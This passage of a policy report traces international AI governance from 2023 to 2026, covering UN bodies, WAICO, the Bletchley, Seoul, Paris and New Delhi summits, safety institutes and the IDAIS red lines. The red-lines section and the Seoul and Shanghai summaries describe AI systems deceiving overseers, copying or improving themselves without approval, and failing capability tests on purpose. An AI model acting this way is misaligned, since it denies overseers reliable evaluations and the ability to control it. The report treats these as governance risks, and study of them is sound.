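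Both powers are also accused of forum-shopping, or taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the answer they want. In the G7 the United States has to persuade six allies and China has no vote, while in the General Assembly China can count on support from many developing countries. Much of the harm falls on small states, because a foreign ministry with two people working on technology cannot follow half a dozen separate processes and will have little influence on most of them.

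### The advisory body and the two resolutions

Guterres announced his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and charities, and included Zeng Yi and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. James Manyika of Google and Carme Artigas, a Spanish official, led the group. It published an interim report that December and a final one in September 2024.

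The members recommended a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They also recommended a fund and a training network for poorer countries, and a framework for sharing data. They did not recommend an agency with the power to inspect, although Guterres was promoting the idea when he announced the group.

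Their findings help to explain why. Many countries had no voice in AI governance, existing efforts were poorly coordinated, and governments often failed to act on what they had agreed. Inspectors would do little to give countries a voice or improve coordination. However, the members wrote that states might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated".

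Frontier AI was already concentrated in the United States and China in 2024, and the risks have become harder to dismiss since the 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents. The case for an agency is now stronger, by the advisory body's own test, than when the body declined to recommend one.

The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024. The United States led the first, adopted on 21 March, which promoted safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the second, adopted on 1 July, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI, and the United States joined more than 140 states in sponsoring it. Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI.

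The Chinese resolution called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", a much milder version of the complaint about technological monopolies. The United States could accept this wording without changing a single export rule. The two governments showed that they could support each other's texts when doing so required almost nothing of them, but they have not often done so since.

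### A dialogue in Geneva and an organisation in Shanghai

The General Assembly acted on two of the advisory body's main recommendations in August 2025 by creating the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel.

By then the United States had a new administration, which took a much harder line. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his country rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. Guterres launched the Dialogue in New York the next day. It is a forum where all member states can compare policies, and it has no power to control AI.

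The first full session took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Guterres argued there that "safety travels with the technology" when governments use the same tests and measures of risk and agree on who is responsible for harm. The Stack reported that he called autonomous weapons his chief concern.

Some observers had hoped the Dialogue would produce more than speeches. In January, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that it aim for a "roadmap" with a common framework for testing frontier models. In November, Guterres was still asking governments to agree on common testing methods.

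China had meanwhile begun to build its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the Geneva meeting opened, 29 countries became founding members by signing the agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Such agreements usually also require ratification before they take full legal effect, and Xinhua's report gives no date for that.

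WAICO's members promise to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, but the organization stands outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. In its 2023 initiative, China had supported talks on a new institution within the UN framework. Guterres does not seem to have objected to the change, as he attended the signing and, according to Xinhua, called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. In the same speech, he warned that a handful of countries could not govern AI.

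WAICO's stated aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The most specific offer Xi made at its launch was 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years. That is useful to a country with few engineers, and it helps explain why governments joined. WAICO's weakness as a way of managing the risks of frontier models is that the United States, which has most of the leading developers, is not a member. It could still matter for safety if large members such as Brazil and Indonesia adopted common standards and required every company selling there, including American ones, to meet them.

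### November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting, partly by video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories. The official text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omitting Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

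The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and named loss of control as one of the risks it should address. They will publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and share warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to provide ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This promise is valuable because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did.

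The French safety group CeSIA told Stanciuc's outlet, The Next Web, that the declaration was weak, and the wording supports this criticism. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the parties set no common limit on risk. They agreed to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

Two of the leading American developers signed the Paris Call, accepting commitments that their own government had not, so in a sense it reaches further into the United States than a treaty among its nine countries could. But a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gains on it, and only the US government can compel it to keep that promise.

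Washington was building a different coalition. On 15 November the State Department announced that ten countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American programme called Pax Silica. Ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the members will cooperate to protect the supply of chips, critical minerals and energy, and to depend less on China. They also want to protect software, ports and technical knowledge, but have not agreed on a shared list of controlled technologies or on binding export restrictions. Some EU countries worried that Washington's proposals were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate.

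| Grouping | Countries | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, July 2026 | 29, including China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon | Development and governance of AI |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain | Safety of frontier models |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November 2026 | The United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | Supply chains for AI |

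China objected to the supply-chain agreement the next day. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to Beijing Daily's *外交部：人工智能是全人类的共同财富* (2026). Her remarks were not about the Paris Call. The complaint repeats the 2023 initiative almost word for word, and it fits the supply-chain agreement better than the Paris Call, because an agreement to rely less on China excludes China by design, while nothing in the Paris text would prevent China from signing it.

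At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres argued for including everyone. He asked member states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He said countries should share information about serious incidents and near misses. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

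Even at a summit on safety, many participants also wanted access to the technology. They proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, and the closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, called for governments and companies to invest more in AI in the Global South. The Paris Call does not offer this kind of help, but any framework will probably have to do so to win support from most UN members.

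The deadline looks very ambitious. President Trump rejected global rules for AI at Shenzhen that same month, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to do most of the persuading. Governments have already missed an earlier deadline of his. In July 2023 he wanted them to finish negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons without human control by 2026, but he was still urging them to start when he addressed the Security Council on 24 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

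## Bletchley Park, November 2023: what the governments agreed

On 1 November 2023, Britain got China and the United States to sign the same text on frontier AI at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, an estate outside London. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and charities attended the two-day summit.

### Why Britain called a summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave his reasons for the summit a week earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations building it, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He thought only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Governments also had no shared understanding of the risks, so he wanted the summit to produce a first international statement about them.

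Sunak did not want the summit to produce rules. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. This was a reasonable position for a first meeting, but it limited what the summit could achieve, since a host that avoids binding rules at home is unlikely to propose them to 27 other countries.

Sunak expected British leadership in safe AI to attract jobs and investment, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) noted that the summit could help the country assert itself in AI governance.

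### The dispute over inviting China

James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed in September that Britain had invited China to the summit. According to HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row*, news had broken the week before that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Cleverly argued that the government could not protect the public from AI while excluding one of the leading countries in the field.

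Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to withdraw China's invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit (Forrest and Devlin, 2023, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, thought the invitation looked like appeasement and made Britain seem weak.

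Some critics of Beijing disagreed with them. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy on China, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that Chinese officials might learn what other countries were doing and then go their own way, but he did not want to exclude them before talks had begun.

Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He admitted he could not be certain China would come.

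Truss's objection would matter a great deal for a treaty that a government could secretly break. It mattered less at Bletchley because the governments promised almost nothing that they could break, which was itself a weakness of the summit. Seely's worry was more practical, and the organisers partly addressed it by holding a broad meeting on the first day and reserving some of the second day's sessions for "like-minded" countries.

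### Who came for China, and what Wu said

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation. Reuters reported that foreign ministry officials would accompany him, along with representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent. Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, also attended. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), does not include Baidu, whose Ernie Bot was then China's nearest equivalent to ChatGPT.

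At the opening session Wu shared a stage with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department had tightened the chip export controls two weeks earlier. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes him as calling for tests based on levels of risk and for people to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Both phrases come from Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the delegation was there partly to promote, according to Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023). Wu was therefore repeating an existing position to a mostly Western audience and conceded nothing new.

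Wu's speech also pointed to two disagreements. He defended the open release of AI models, which some Western governments and companies were beginning to question. He also said that all countries had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took this as a reference to the chip controls (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*).

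### The Bletchley Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration on the first day of the summit, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states that the most significant capabilities of frontier models have the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that might amplify disinformation.

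The governments were more guarded about control. They wrote that substantial risks may arise from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might do something its makers did not want. They did not mention extinction or a permanent loss of control. A group of Chinese and Western scientists had been much blunter in a statement issued the day before.

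The declaration defines frontier AI slightly more broadly than Britain's discussion paper does. Its definition also covers "specific narrow AI" that could be comparably harmful, so a specialised tool for designing proteins could qualify.

The governments undertook to:

- identify the safety risks they share, and build a scientific understanding of them that keeps up with the technology
- develop their own policies to deal with those risks, including ways to test models and more expertise inside government
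- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- keep up a global dialogue and bring in more countries
- meet again in 2024.

They also declared that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. However, they only encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

The declaration does not require any government to change a law, stop a project or warn another government about an accident. It sets no limit on training compute or model capabilities, and its only deadline is the 2024 meeting. The signatories did not create an organisation, agree on any means of verification or set a penalty for ignoring the declaration, and they left out military AI. "Where appropriate" or "as appropriate" appears five times, including once in the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate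 act" on frontier risks.

The governments also accepted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could sign the declaration without changing any of its policies. China had asked for similar freedom at the Security Council in July. The wording also suited Britain, since Sunak did not want to regulate yet, and elsewhere in the declaration the governments wrote that countries should consider "pro-innovation" rules.

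### The second day

On 2 November a smaller group issued a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participating governments as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China nor any Chinese company joined.

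The governments recognised their "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders test frontier models built in their countries, both before and after release. The tests would cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. The governments planned to share the results, when it was safe, with other countries where the model would be used, and to work towards common methods and standards.

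This was closer to a working arrangement than anything in the declaration, but it was still voluntary. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described it as non-binding, and the statement gives nobody the power to delay a model that fails a test. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) made it sound firmer than it was, saying that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. The statement itself says they "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to collaborate on testing.

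Some participants wanted to go much further by turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models early in training, and limiting how often a system may fail or surprise its operators. One idea was to presume a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, either for all current models or only for those above a certain capability level. The chair's summary left these proposals for the later summits in South Korea and France.

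Wu's role that day is less clear. Forrest and Devlin had reported before the summit that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day. Wu did not appear on the British list of "like-minded" participants, in the official handshakes or in the group photograph. But on 3 November his ministry said he had attended, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023). A British spokesperson declined to discuss the attendance of individual countries.

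Other writers support the ministry's account, though they may have relied on it. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist on the UN's advisory body, and Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, took it as fact that Wu attended closed meetings of government leaders. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), they considered Wu's presence notable but necessary, given China's influence. The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials attended on both days.

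None of these accounts shows that Wu was present when the others discussed testing. Sunak led a small group of leaders and companies, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was due to lead separate meetings of ministers. Wu may well have been present for the agreement on the "State of the Science" report, since Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that every country had promised to nominate experts for it.

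China agreed to the Bletchley declaration and probably took part in at least one closed meeting on the second day, but it did not join the statement on testing. The summit is therefore not evidence that Beijing accepts outside tests of its frontier models.

It is also unclear whether China refused to join the testing statement or never had the chance. Its ministry would not explain. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" sessions for like-minded countries, and the statement refers to collaboration between governments "with aligned interests". Both suggest that Britain designed the arrangement without China. Britain had a practical reason to do so, because officials who test whether a model can help make weapons learn a good deal about how it could, and they would not want to share that with a rival.

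### A first step or a photograph

In the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), Donelan called the declaration "an important first step". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, welcomed China because "we need to have China on board" for the really big catastrophic risks (Tang, 2023, *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety*). Concordia AI thought China's active participation and signature showed an appetite for engaging with other countries on AI.

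Drexel was much more sceptical. He told Henshall that "you really miss the forest for the trees" if you conclude that the two powers are coming together on AI. In his view, the United States had declared "something close to economic war" on China with its chip controls. He added that American diplomats had tried to separate common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry, but believed that China kept using these problems for leverage. This is how Washington saw the problem, as Drexel acknowledged, and Chinese diplomats could make a similar complaint about the chip controls.

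Robert Trager, who also helped write the plan for an International AI Organization, replied that the United States and China did not need good relations to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 despite their rivalry. This shows that rivals can cooperate, but the treaty was an easier case than AI, where serious limits would have to bind the United States and China themselves.

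Hall and Ray also suggested that governments agreed at Bletchley because "nebulous long-term risks" require little action yet, and so may unite them more easily than present problems such as disinformation, copyright and election interference. This explanation fits the declaration well but the testing statement less well, since the governments and companies involved expected to start testing models the following year.

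Drexel was right that the summit had not changed relations between Washington and Beijing, but Donelan had claimed less than that. Britain got China to sign a statement about catastrophic harm and to keep attending, but China did not join the testing arrangement, which was the part of the summit with the most practical value.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits continued, but their subject changed. The main texts were all non-binding.

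| Meeting | Text | United States | China | What the text said on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and problems of control |
| Bletchley Park, 2 November 2023 | Statement on safety testing | Joined | Did not join | Governments and companies would collaborate on tests before and after release |
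| Seoul, 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Signed | Did not sign | Governments would build links between their AI safety institutes |
| Seoul, 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Governments would develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy |
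| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Secure, trustworthy and robust AI builds trust and increases the benefits |

The Seoul ministers wrote the most specific text on frontier risks. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to a non-state group trying to acquire chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the points at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit.

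China took part in the discussions in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' text. The participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent. Sixteen companies, including one from China, made separate safety commitments. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government welcomed China's engagement but did not say why China had not signed. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' text either, so not signing does not necessarily mean hostility to it.

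In Paris, China and the United States switched positions. China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who outranked Wu, and signed the final statement with around 60 other countries, according to RTHK (2025). The United States, under its new administration, and Britain refused to sign. The statement covered only civilian uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and did not set the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul. Britain complained that the text contained too little on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The complaint was fair, although critics had said much the same about the Bletchley Declaration.

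China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Its seven themes include economic growth, science, wider access to AI, and secure and trusted systems (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The declaration mentioned voluntary projects such as pooling research but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). It had 88 endorsements at first, from 86 countries and two international organisations, and 91 by a later count in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

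Part of this change addressed a real criticism of Bletchley. Hall and Ray had pointed out that the non-governmental guests in 2023 were mostly European and American. These guests received their invitations a month or less beforehand, while British visas took three weeks on average. Later hosts brought in many more countries, which had good reason to care about access to AI as well as its dangers. By New Delhi, however, the attention to frontier risks that justified the first summit had largely gone. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments".

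Signatures are a poor measure of cooperation on safety. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi text, which required very little of them. But a weak text does not guarantee agreement, since the United States refused to sign the one in Paris.

### The safety institutes and their network

The institutes have had more practical effect than the declarations. Sunak announced a British AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million of government money. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one on 1 November, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. The British institute's first task was to prepare tests in time for the models companies would release in 2024. It had no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so it depended on the companies' cooperation.

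In Seoul, leaders of the same eleven governments that had joined the Bletchley testing statement said they aimed to connect such institutes in an international network. They mentioned sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating tests. The network, which did not include China, began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

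Governments soon began to drop the word "safety". In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work fairly accurately. Members have run joint tests on the same models, including tests in several languages and tests of AI agents, to find out why testers get different results and how to make the results comparable.

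Members can do this kind of work without China. They can download and test Chinese open-weight models without China's permission. But they cannot test unreleased Chinese models, and the network has no agreed way to check how Chinese testers conclude that a model is safe. A future agreement on thresholds would require both sides to trust each other's measurements, so China's absence could become a bigger problem.

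Britain maintained separate contact with China. Officials from the two countries held an AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Chinese co-chair, Sun Xiaobo, headed the ministry's arms control department.

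## Unofficial meetings of Chinese and Western researchers

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) took place from 18 to 20 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. More than twenty scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The conveners were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

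### What the Ditchley signatories wanted

The organisers released a joint statement on 31 October, the day before the summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) attributes its warning to "the expert attendees", but Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang headed, reports that only some of them signed. The statement has 19 signatures, so most attendees probably signed. Four signatories worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Zeng Yi and HongJiang Zhang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI.

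The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to:

- make registration compulsory for models above a set level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them
- monitor large data centres and track AI incidents
- require independent audits of frontier developers' security and of their models' safety
- define red lines, and immediately shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies
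- make developers of the most advanced models show, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross those lines.

Developers would also have to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests and after release. A wrong prediction would show that a company did not understand its model, even if the model had done no harm. The shutdown rule would be harder to apply, because a company can switch off the copies on its own servers but cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

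The signatories called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. The four conveners also helped write *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which came out within a week of the meeting and recommended the same one-third share. The two documents therefore reflect the opinions of overlapping groups. Developers would find it easy to meet a spending target by counting product work as safety research, since much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product.

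On international arrangements, the signatories asked only for an "international coordination process", although some press reports said they had called for an international regulatory body.

### Other channels in 2023

Scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met people from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the talks in January 2024. The organisers had briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which retells that report. One source said international safety standards could not be set without an agreement between "this group of actors". DailyAI reported that Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were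 absent. Any agreement reached at the talks would therefore have left out most of the Chinese companies that had to follow it.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Colin Kahl, the former Pentagon official who led the American side, said at a Brookings event (Brookings, 2025) that they had held 11 rounds by January 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun et al., 2026) records 14 rounds by June 2026.

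This group deals with the military questions that most AI safety meetings avoid. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the two teams agreed that weapons using AI should comply with the laws of war and remain under appropriate human control, and that people must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Much of their work has been on vocabulary. By February 2023 the Chinese team had proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they had jointly interpreted 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). A year later in Munich they discussed the first six, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions each government already used and did not try to write a common one. If one government calls a drone autonomous only when nobody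 can recall it, and the other includes any drone that picks its own targets, they will understand a ban they both sign to cover different weapons.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, acted on his own as an unofficial channel between the two countries. Xi Jinping received him in Beijing on 20 July 2023, according to *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Both sides expected him to explain China's thinking to Washington, a source told the South China Morning Post (*Henry Kissinger’s ‘heart-to-heart’ talks with Xi Jinping in China*). That October, Kissinger and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control*. They argued that the United States and China both had an overriding interest in preventing the spread of AI models that could cause a global catastrophe,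 and should together lead a new arms control regime, according to The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*. This argument gives the two countries less reason to limit their own dangerous models than to keep such models from others.

### Red lines

A red line is a capability or behaviour that the parties agree no AI system may have or show. The Ditchley signatories wanted red lines but did not name any. The second dialogue, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, did. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

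1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
3. substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can cross the other lines, or is likely to.

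Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended, found "remarkable agreement" on the lines, according to Silicon UK. The first, fourth and fifth lines forbid a system from having a certain ability, even if it never uses it. The second forbids an action, and the third forbids an effect on what people can do.

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to improve a company's training code, and overnight the agent rewrites the code, tests its changes and trains a slightly better model of its own kind. The first red line covers this, because the signatories included the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. The engineer approved the task but never saw the changes, and she helped only by leaving the computers on. If a general instruction counts as approval, the line allows almost any automated AI research, but if she must approve every change, a company that uses agents to write its code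 could cross the line many times a day. If the agent could have done all this without being asked, it had already crossed the line before she gave the instruction.

Abilities are also difficult to measure. A system that passes a test for a dangerous ability clearly has it, but one that fails may only have needed a better prompt or another tool. Deception, which the fifth line covers, makes measurement harder because a system that can hide its abilities may fail on purpose. A regulator who wanted to rely on tests for the other four lines would first have to rule out deception, using tests that the system might also fail on purpose.

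Someone then has to put numbers on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". For weapons, the usual method is to compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. By April 2026, controlled studies had found that models helped substantially with writing virology laboratory protocols, and models could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. Whether that crosses the third line depends on whether an examiner counts help with one stage or only help that enables someone to complete a weapon.

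The Beijing signatories wanted reliable tests in place before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross one, using experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. For enforcement, the signatories proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met common standards. This proposal closely resembles the plan for an International AI Organization, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote that plan, signed the statement.

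Chinese scientists have also developed the idea of red lines separately. Zeng, Guan and colleagues propose them for the people and organisations behind advanced AI as well as for the systems. This would simplify enforcement in one respect, because a court could punish a company for starting a forbidden training run without first establishing what the model can do.

### Venice, Shanghai and London

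The series continued, and its subject changed with the technology.

| Meeting | Main concern | Principal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Registration, audits, shutdown procedures and a third of research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Five red lines, with access to markets as the incentive |
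| Venice, September 2024 | Poor preparation for global AI risks | Emergency agreements and institutions, safety guarantees from developers, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Safety tests and monitoring, verifiable red lines with an international body to support them, and safer designs |
| London, April 2026 | Cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups | Tests before release, restricted access to dangerous abilities, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

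In Venice the signatories went beyond the "process" of 2023 and asked for a body to coordinate between countries, which they considered only a first step. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the Noema article that printed the statement, includes their proposals for incident reporting and contingency plans. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. A senior official from Singapore's media and technology regulator also signed, which brought the meeting close to Track 1.5.

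The signatories at the Shanghai meeting treated deception by AI as an existing problem. They wrote that some AI systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them, according to IDAIS. They therefore asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text of the London statement, from a meeting at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026. The signatories expected that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They said frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They called on governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a "legal compact"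 because voluntary commitments were not enough. For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological material from the training data, though they did not expect this to work for long without other safeguards.

The systems that the London signatories described had come close to the fourth Beijing line, and may have crossed it. The Ditchley signatories had wanted governments to shut down a system immediately if it crossed a red line. The London signatories instead asked developers to give trusted defenders early access and to check the identity of other users. This is more realistic for a commercial product with millions of customers, but it means the red line did not work as a strict limit.

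The idea of red lines also spread beyond these meetings. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, presented a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not reached an agreement.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records seven areas for red lines that experts raised at a 2025 meeting in Athens. The Beijing signatories had left out three of these: AI control of critical infrastructure, autonomous weapons and military escalation, and human rights and justice. A longer list may win more supporters, but the United States and China are less likely to both sign it, because both want military AI and they have quarrelled over human rights for decades.

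### From private talks to public policy

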